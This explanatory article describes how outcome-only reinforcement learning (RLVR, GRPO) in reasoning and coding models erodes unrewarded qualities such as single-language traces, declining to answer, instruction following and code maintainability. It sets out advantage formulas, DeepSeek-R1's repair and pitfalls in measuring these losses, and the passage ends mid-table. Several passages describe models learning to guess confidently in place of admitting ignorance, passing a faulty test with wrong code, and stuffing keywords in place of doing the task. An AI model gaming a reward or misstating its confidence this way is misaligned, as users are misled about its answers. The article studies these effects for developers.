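# What reasoning and coding models lose when training rewards only correct outcomes

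## What an outcome-only reward pays for and what it leaves out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A coding model writes, repairs and tests programs. Since 2024, developers have built much of the skill of both through reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the result, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Scores have risen a great deal, but over the same period developers and outside researchers have reported losses in qualities that the reward does not measure. Some models switch languages in the middle of a trace, or write traces that people cannot follow. Some produce working code that is hard to maintain, or answer confidently where an earlier model would have written "I don't know". Most of the explanation lies in how the training works, and one short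 formula describes much of it.

### From predicting text to passing checks

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Every token of an example is a training target, so the model learns the examples' language, layout and tone as well as their content.

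In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. A scoring system gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that second model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). JetBrains chose RLVR for its Mellum 2 models because every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check. The company therefore did not need a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) puts it.

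People who compare two answers tend to mark down a garbled one even if its last line is right. Replacing them with a program that only compares the last line with an answer key removes that penalty.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about as pure an example of outcome-only reward as there is. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the pretrained model only on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For maths, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise; for competition programming, it comes from running the code on test cases. The format reward is for putting the reasoning between a designated pair of tags. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

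### The advantage formula

The algorithm behind that run is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice needed an additional large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares the model's answers with one another. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, the checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and output $i$ receives the advantage

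$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. With outcome-only rewards, every token in an output gets the same advantage. If the final answer is correct, a line of Chinese in the middle of an English derivation is therefore reinforced as much as the rest of the output, whether or not it helped.

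Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change any advantage, so a format reward has no effect once all the outputs comply. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong. For example, if one of eight answers is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven right ones get +0.38 each.

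### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a maths question. Four mix languages, and three of those are correct. The other four use one language, and two of those are correct. Five of the eight are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and a wrong one gets −1.29.

| Kind of answer | Correct | Wrong | Average reward | Average advantage |
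|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes languages | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
| Keeps to one language | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.26 |

The update makes language mixing more likely, even though a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not it mixes languages. This happens only because the mixed answers were correct more often, and here that difference comes from a single answer. That is weak evidence that mixing helps reasoning, but the algorithm applies the update anyway.

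Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the general rule for a model that chooses between two verdicts on a program. They use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division. If the model picks one kind of answer with probability $h$, and the two kinds earn average rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then a group of $n$ samples pushes toward the first kind with an expected strength of

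$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

In the example, with $n = 8$, $h = 0.5$ and a reward gap of 0.25, the push is about 0.44. At $h = 0.95$, when nearly every answer mixes languages, it falls to 0.08. The push favours whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward, but it works only while both kinds still appear in the samples. This makes late repairs harder, because once single-language answers have almost vanished, the samples would rarely include one to reinforce, even if the reward favoured them.

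### Drift when the reward has no preference

If three answers of each kind are correct instead, both kinds have an average advantage of zero. The reward then favors neither language, but the mix of languages may still change.

A trait that the reward ignores can still drift during training. If a group has four answers that mix languages and four that don't, and each has a 75% chance of being right, the two kinds get the same number right only about a third of the time. Otherwise one kind does better by chance, and the update favours it. These effects cancel out on average over many hypothetical training runs, but a developer has only one run, in which they add up to a random walk. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses this drift for different correct solutions to the same problem. In the noise-free version of its model, GRPO leaves the relative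 odds of two correct solutions unchanged. With finite batches, the odds follow an equation of the kind that population geneticists use for neutral genes, which can spread or die out by chance. GRPO has no force that brings the odds back.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of maths datasets, each with its own recognisable format, and then trained them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The outputs soon converged on the format of a single dataset, usually but not always the most accurate one. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and moved to the second. Another model began from similar shares but had more of the first format in its pretraining data. It converged on the first format, although the second was more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy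 then fell.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked habits with no obvious bearing on correctness, in a model pretrained on only one of the datasets. Its docstrings (the descriptive text at the top of a function) went from a mixture of quotation-mark styles to a single style. This could be drift, or it could be a side effect if that style happened to go along with a way of writing programs that earned more reward. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Most of these runs used models of 150 million parameters and PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. At a billion parameters, training favoured a different format, so the direction of such a change in a small model is a poor guide to its direction in a large one.

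### Three ways to lose a quality

The mildest way an unrewarded quality can change is by drift, in which the reward neither preserves the quality nor works against it.

Training can also remove a quality because giving it up improves the score, as giving up a single language does in the original eight-answer example. The gap in accuracy does not have to be large, because training pushes the model in the same direction at every step for as long as the gap lasts. DeepSeek's experience suggests that keeping to one language can reduce accuracy in this way. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and a reward for keeping to one language in the later DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered performance.

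The third way is harsher because the reward favors the opposite of the quality. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a factual question beyond its knowledge. Six are guesses, one of which is correct by luck, and two are "I don't know". Only the lucky guess earns a reward. The guesses get an average advantage of +0.13, while the two honest answers get −0.38 each. If no guess is lucky, all eight rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. Declining to answer can tie with guessing but never beat it, unless the developer also rewards declining.

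These losses are not certain. The Allen Institute for AI reported that RLVR improved Tülu 3 on its target benchmarks while performance on other tasks held steady. A quality may even improve without being directly rewarded. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, with DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 only 81, as the guessing example would predict. But R1 also had a lower calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the questions both models attempted, the error was 0.496 for V3 and 0.317 for R1. R1's training also included SFT and human-preference rewards, so these differences can't be attributed to RLVR alone. Tu and colleagues call the side effects an "RLVR tax" and regard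 it as neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

### What the KL penalty protects

GRPO as DeepSeek published it contains one term that discourages change in general, the KL penalty. This term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It subtracts an amount from the training objective that grows with the difference and is scaled by a coefficient, $\beta$. Because the penalty applies to any departure from the reference copy, one might expect it to preserve language, style and everything else that the reward omits.

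How much it preserves depends on whether the reward differs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known form of the best possible solution to the penalised problem. In that solution the odds between any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \exp\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

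where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and $R$ the reward. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep their old odds. So in principle the penalty does counteract drift. If the rewards differ, it can be overwhelmed. A reward difference of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$ multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$. With the coefficient of 0.04 that DeepSeek had used for DeepSeekMath, the same difference multiplies them by about 12.

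DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. The company reasoned that a long run takes the model far from its starting point, and a fixed reference would limit what it could explore. But a penalty with a moving reference limits only how fast the model changes. If the model had started mixing languages by step 400, the penalty would no longer have discouraged it from doing so. Other developers omit the penalty, as in the RLVR experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which keeps no reference model.

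In theory, a weak penalty should be harmless. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best solution approaches the original model with its wrong answers filtered out and the odds among its right answers unchanged. In the example of the eight answers, if half of the original model's answers mix languages, three in five would do so after filtering, so mixing would rise from 50% to 60% and no further.

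But real networks cannot delete wrong answers one at a time, and Dymetman argues that the reassurance therefore fails for them. One of his toy examples has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost exactly as the filtered model would. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. For small enough $\beta$ (below about 0.06, with his numbers), the second candidate scores higher on the penalised objective because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh the loss of nearly all the variety.

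A stronger penalty can help. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept giving some answers in a format that disappeared at the lower value, and its final accuracy was similar. But a stronger penalty discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

### A missing term and a faulty test

Failing to reward a quality is different from measuring correctness badly. Bottman and Oblomkov use a small Python function that can illustrate both. The function should return the $n$-th term of an arithmetic progression, $a + (n-1)d$. A faulty version computes $a + (n-2)d$ instead. For $a = 1$, $n = 5$ and $d = 2$, the correct version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7. But if the only test has $d = 0$, both return $a$ and pass. A reward based on that test is meant to measure correctness, but it also rewards incorrect code.

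Giving the correct function's variables misleading names, or surrounding its formula with forty lines of needless code, makes it harder to maintain but doesn't change what it does. It still passes every possible test of its behaviour, as it should. Improving those tests won't fix the problem, because the reward doesn't measure maintainability.

The faults also behave differently in training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), from Cognichip AI and the University of Toronto, found that random checking errors mostly just slow learning, provided the checker still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) warns that patterned errors are more dangerous because a model can learn a consistent bad habit from them, although in its arithmetic experiments one patterned error, rejecting right answers, did no more harm than random noise.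 When the checker accepts a wrong answer, the training log records a success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealised model of training, that even the complete record gives no advantage in detecting these errors. Somebody has to audit a sample of the responses by other means. For a quality that isn't rewarded, the log may be accurate and still contain no useful information.

### The order of work

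Investigating a suspected loss starts with listing what the reward omits. A simple way to make the list is to score two outputs that differ in only one property. If the scores match, that property is unrewarded. For R1-Zero's reward, the list would include nearly everything except correctness and the tags.

Then the developer measures each listed quality before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts. Without the earlier measurement, nobody can tell whether the model lost a quality in training or never had it. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared once the comparisons used matching budgets, prompts and dataset versions. Unmatched conditions could distort comparisons of readability or candour in the same way.

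The bonus needed to restore a lost quality depends on how the quality was lost. In the tied version of the eight-answer example, a bonus of 0.1 for keeping to one language would be enough, because both kinds of answer otherwise earn the same average reward. In the original version, mixed-language answers lead by 0.25 in average reward and would still lead by 0.15 after that bonus. A bonus above 0.25 would put single-language answers ahead, but it would push the model toward answers that are right half the time and away from answers that are right three times in four. The developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for keeping to one language.

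The last step is to check the repair by measuring both accuracy and the quality it was meant to improve, using a different measure from the one in the reward. DeepSeek's language reward, for example, is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language, so a trace can score a perfect 1 and still be impossible to follow.

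## Testing whether the training caused the loss

Suppose a company's new reasoning model writes "I don't know" far less often than its older assistant. The reward for correct answers is an obvious possible cause, because a model can earn it by guessing but not by admitting that it doesn't know. But the two models may also differ in their pretraining data, their supervised fine-tuning and the prompts used to test them. To show that the reward caused the drop, the company needs a comparison that changes the reward and keeps nearly everything else the same.

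### Comparisons, strongest first

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same training run with and without one reward term | The effect of that term on this model | Whether other models or longer runs would give the same result |
| The same model before and after reinforcement learning | The effect of the whole stage | Whether the reward, the training questions or the length of the run was responsible |
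| A released reasoning model against its non-reasoning sibling | That people who switch models will notice a difference | Which stage of training caused it |
| A ranking of unrelated models | Which model does best now | Nearly everything about causes |

DeepSeek made one of the strongest kinds of comparison by training a model with and without its language reward. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) added a control worth copying, a training run with random rewards. After they used SFT to teach a model to reason in Greek, 24% of its answers lacked the requested final line. RLVR cut that share to 2.5%, while random rewards left it flat. Any further training can change a model, so the random-reward run shows how much change to expect from a reward that carries no information. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also set their criteria for success before training,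 and they reported that a 9.1-point rise in obedience to an explicit request to think in English fell short.

Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's training, but they can compare the models from before and after it if the company releases both. In the text-only experiments of *CFA* (2026), benchmark averages moved by less than one point after reinforcement learning, and the largest drop on a single benchmark was 7.2%. One model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after GRPO training on school maths. In tests of visual skills, however, individual skills fell by as much as 67.4% after the same kind of training while the averages stayed flat, so each quality needs its own score.

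Sibling comparisons are common because anyone with access to both models can make them. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 satisfied 85.2% of the constraints in the IFEval test, while its reasoning sibling, DeepSeek-R1, satisfied 83.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied 90.6% without extended thinking and 90.2% with it. The paper warns that such pairs are not fully controlled, since the reasoning model may have gone through additional training stages.

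Rankings of different models are even weaker evidence that training caused a loss. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems, each with one to three extra instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Qwen3-14B followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B on only 13.6%. But Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was made by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored only 16.0% on the same test. A loss from that training can therefore explain at most about two points of the 37-point gap.

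### Did reinforcement learning stop the models declining?

Tu and colleagues divide their "RLVR tax" into three parts: models make more confident errors, follow instructions less well, and carry greater safety and privacy risks. They attribute these risks to long reasoning traces, which give attackers more to exploit and can expose private text. For the first part, they tabulate results on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. The counts come from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which also names the models.

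In the table, "shared" questions are those that both the ordinary assistant and the reasoning models of the same size attempted. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model | Training | Not attempted | Accuracy, shared | Calibration error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT on reasoning traces | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
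| DeepCoder-14B | The SFT model above, plus RL on code | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning traces | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | The SFT model above, plus RL on maths | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including RL | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

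The number of questions the 14B model left unattempted fell from 1,136 for the assistant to 102 after SFT, and was 103 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore did not cause the drop at this size, though comparing only the assistant with the RL model could suggest that it did. At 32B, the count had already fallen by more than 2,400 before reinforcement learning, which reduced it by another 13. Reinforcement learning also slightly reduced the calibration error at both sizes.

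The two SFT models may never have learned to decline questions, because they started from the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 and didn't have the general training that the assistants received. This weakens the comparison with the assistants. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked two reasoning models that did start from assistants. Unattempted questions still fell from 2,492 to 43 at 32B and from 1,107 to 78 at 70B, so SFT on reasoning traces can remove the habit of declining.

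Reinforcement learning could still be partly responsible. Few refusals remained after SFT, so the table can't show how reinforcement learning would have affected an assistant that still declined often. The SFT examples also came from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the smaller models may have learned a behavior that the reward had created in that version.

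The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 is also hard to interpret because R1 was both better calibrated and more accurate on the shared questions. Tu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with both gains, but R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, as Zeng and colleagues point out. In an earlier comparison that they cite, OpenAI's o1 declined more often than GPT-4o, the reverse of the DeepSeek result, and was better calibrated.

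Whether fewer refusals count as a loss depends on the answers that replace them. The 14B SFT model attempted at least 1,034 questions that the assistant had declined and got 2.4% of them right, or about 25 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones. R1 did much better on the questions that only it attempted, getting 11.4% right, but it still gave roughly eight wrong answers for each right one. The calibration figures in the table exclude these questions, so V3 gets no credit for declining them.

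Other work also suggests that SFT often causes damage. Of the training stages that *CapTrack* (2026) compared, instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT, caused the most forgetting, and training on preferences caused much less. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which SFT lowered performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem and later reinforcement learning partly restored it. It also reports that Yao and colleagues, who compared whole training pipelines, found more hallucination after SFT alone or reinforcement learning alone than after both.

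### Losses in instruction following

For the second part of the tax, Tu and colleagues rely on other people's experiments. The most useful is by Fu and colleagues, who trained the same pretrained models in several ways. For SFT they used about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One version added 0.1 to the reward if the output contained the special markers around its reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

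| Training | Obeyed every instruction | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| SFT | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| RL only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| RL only, with the format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

SFT again caused most of the loss, and after further training with reinforcement learning the model followed instructions on one fewer problem out of 420. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the number by 23. The small format reward recovered 17 of those problems, even though it had nothing to do with the users' instructions, but it lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 points. It brought no improvement in two models that had already specialised in maths.

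The results for the other models are weaker evidence. On 420 problems, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 10.00% to 9.52% after reinforcement learning, a difference of two problems. All four models' scores fell, which suggests a real effect, but only the 7B model's drop is large enough to stand out from chance variation.

The loss of obedience may be partly due to the length of the model's answers. Fu and colleagues continued training a small distilled model with the same outcome-only reward but different limits on answer length. The model started at 17.1% obedience and 36.1% maths accuracy. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, obedience rose to 19.1% and accuracy fell to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, obedience fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

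Long reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions even without further training. When Li and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason step by step, 13 of 14 did worse on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace separates the instruction too far from the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A before-and-after comparison in which only the later model reasons at length will therefore count an effect of reasoning as an effect of training.

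RLVR can also improve instruction following if the reward measures it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for satisfying constraints that a program could check. On IFBench, which tests 58 kinds of constraint absent from training, the model's score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

But the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the answer to include certain keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords instead of working out the price.

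Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward from a model of human preferences. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, losing about three-quarters of its original gain. The new run also sampled 8 answers per prompt instead of the standard 16, so the added reward may not account for the whole difference.

### Losses that come from the measurement

Some apparent losses disappear when the test changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned variants did worse than the original model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the variants did better than the original by 1.7 points. The agreement among the 12 variants had not made the first result more reliable, because the same fault in the test affected them all.

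Changing a model's settings can change its calibration even when its weights stay the same. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning budgets for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On SimpleQA, more reasoning increased the calibration error, and the models had more trouble following the requested format. A company that raises the default reasoning budget along with a new release could mistake these effects for damage from training.

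Giving two models the same token limit can also make the comparison unfair. In Tu and colleagues' runs, the median output on AIME 2024 was 990 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and 16,363 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A limit of 8,000 tokens would cut off most of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers, and a scorer might record them as format failures or refusals.

**Sampling budgets.** Developers sometimes give the trained model more attempts than the model they compare it with. Tu and colleagues re-tested published models by averaging 32 single attempts per question, using the same checker and family of prompts for all of them. Open-RS3, a 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. In the re-test it got 30.9%, slightly below the 31.2% of the model it started from. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues,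 2025) also compared the two models and found no significant difference.

Not every correction erased the gain. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, dropped from 43.1% to 38.5% but kept a lead of about seven points. One Nemotron model scored higher on the AMC 2023 competition than its developers had reported. Tu and colleagues caution that some of these gaps also reflect different metrics. The matched figures are the ones to use when weighing a lost quality against gained accuracy, because a 15-point gain that seemed to justify the loss may not be real.

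A lower score after training may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed of the evaluation gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and that scores varied most on small tests. They also found that changing the hardware could move a score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small.

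Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal how much a second training run would differ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one SFT run with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed on each side is about

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

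for a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs and one of 3.2 points about 40. Few developers can afford that, and three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$ in the first place.

Some qualities vary much less between runs than accuracy does. The traces were in Greek in all three runs, while the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. One run on each side of the comparison might be enough to detect a large change of language, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a change in this kind of format failure.

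**Contaminated tests.** If a model saw the test questions in pretraining, its score partly measures memory. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question and let them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500, an older test, but on none of the newer AIME 2025 questions. A small Llama model did so on 2.8% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. Besides inflating gains, memorization can hide a loss, because a model can keep its score on a familiar test after its reasoning has got worse.

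**AI judges.** When no program can check a quality, researchers often use another model to grade it. A software bug led Kirouane and Petrocheilos's judge to score one model's Greek grammar as worse after fine-tuning. The bug had put a stray marker in front of otherwise correct answers, and the judge marked them wrong. After the fix, the scores showed that the model had improved, from 32 correct out of 57 to 40 out of 58. Tu and colleagues warn that the order of the options can shift a judge's scores by as much as the gains that papers report.

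### A minimum standard for reporting

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard in three parts. The first is to give both models the same sampling budget, plot accuracy against the number of attempts and use at least three seeds. The second is to measure reliability by reporting the number of unattempted questions, accuracy on shared questions and a calibration measure. If an AI judge grades the answers, the developer should also score the same outputs under several judge prompts and report the spread. The third is to check for contamination and include at least one test that shows no sign of it.

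The standard would catch most of the measurement faults above, though three seeds are few for a test like AIME. Tu and colleagues say that the standard requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of instruction following, but their final list includes neither. The standard also doesn't deal with causes, so a comparison of V3 with R1 could satisfy every item without showing which stage of training made the difference. Tu and colleagues leave experiments that add or remove reward terms to future work.

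### What to record before training starts

Much of this evidence is cheap to collect beforehand and impossible to recover later.

- **Checkpoints.** Save the model after pretraining, after SFT and immediately before reinforcement learning. Note which model wrote the SFT examples.
- **Reward.** Write down every term and its weight, the KL coefficient and any schedule for replacing the reference copy. If the budget allows, plan a run without the suspect term or with random rewards.
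- **Baselines.** Score each unrewarded quality separately, and keep the full outputs so that a corrected scorer or judge can grade them again.
- **Refusals.** Record them question by question, since totals alone won't show which questions both models attempted.
- **Settings.** Fix the prompts, answer format, temperature, reasoning budget, token limit, number of attempts, hardware and software versions.
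- **Noise.** Repeat the baseline evaluation with different seeds. Repeat a short training run too, if possible.
- **Tests.** Record the version and publication date of each test, and include one that is newer than the pretraining data.
- **Judges.** Keep the judge's version and prompt, and have people check a sample of its grades.
- **Threshold.** Decide how large a drop would count as a loss before seeing any results.

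## Finding and correcting mixed languages in reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only for correct answers in the right format, reached 77.9% on AIME 2024, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. But its traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests this happened because the pretrained model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. That explains why R1-Zero could mix them, but leaves open why the mixing survived training and whether it improved the reasoning.

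### The repair, stage by stage

DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model instead of training R1-Zero further, and used R1-Zero to generate examples for a short round of SFT, the cold start. R1-Zero answered thousands of prompts several times each, and DeepSeek kept the responses that had correct answers and no repetition or language mixing. DeepSeek then instructed DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite these traces and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators wrote conversational versions for DeepSeek-V3 to imitate and checked its output.

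DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning with a new reward for keeping to one language. It sampled traces from the resulting model, kept the correct ones and discarded any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and used the whole set for a second round of SFT. This round also started from the pretrained model, so the language habits from the first reinforcement stage reached the final model only through the filtered examples.

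The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correctness, human preferences and language consistency. DeepSeek still saw the model mix languages during this stage, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
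| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| First RL stage, with language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Second SFT | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Second RL stage (DeepSeek-R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The cold-start model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on instruction following and 19 points lower on AIME, a loss that DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered the AIME points, but R1 scored 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. These losses may have little to do with language, because the stages also changed the style and subject matter of the training data. None of the tests in the table measures language consistency, so the scores don't show how much each stage reduced the mixing.

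The computing for the repair was fairly cheap. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero cost $202,000, creating the SFT data cost $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000. These figures exclude the annotators' time.

### The language reward

As a formula, DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

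A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in another language scores 0.95. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the other rewards.

To test the language consistency reward, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning with and without it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the same cold-start data as R1. Without the reward, the model's language consistency fell as training went on, so the clean cold-start examples were not enough to keep it in one language. With the reward, consistency held steady, mathematics scores were about the same as without it, and coding scores were slightly worse.

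Later papers often state that the language reward made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate, but the evidence is this single comparison on a model about a hundred times smaller.

### When the reward outweighs an accuracy lead

The earlier example of eight answers shows how the reward can fail. There, mixed-language answers are right 75% of the time and single-language answers 50%. Suppose that the single-language answers score 1 for consistency and the mixed ones score $c$. The average rewards are then $0.75 + c$ and $1.50$, and training favours a single language only if

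$$1 - c > 0.25$$

The gap in consistency has to exceed the gap in accuracy.

| Consistency of mixed answers | Average reward, mixed | Average reward, one language | Average advantage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.50 | −0.05 |

At 0.8, training still makes mixing more likely, though much less strongly than without the language reward, when the average advantage was +0.26. At 0.7, training makes mixing less likely. So this reward works best against heavy mixing. A trace with one foreign word in 25 loses only 0.04, which a five-point lead in accuracy would outweigh.

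Easy questions partly offset this weakness. If all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only in language consistency, and GRPO magnifies even a tiny difference when it divides by the standard deviation. It then discourages one answer with a few foreign words among seven clean ones as strongly as one wrong answer among seven right ones, whether the rewards differ by 0.2 or 0.002. This may partly explain why the consistency reward worked in DeepSeek's 7B experiment.

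### Tracing the mixing to a stage of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage at which mixing appears. They gave ten models from two families the 500 problems of MATH-500 in English and in Chinese. A program removed formulas, digits and common mathematical terms from the traces and counted the switches between the two languages in what was left. On English prompts there was almost no mixing. These are some of the results for Chinese prompts:

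| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
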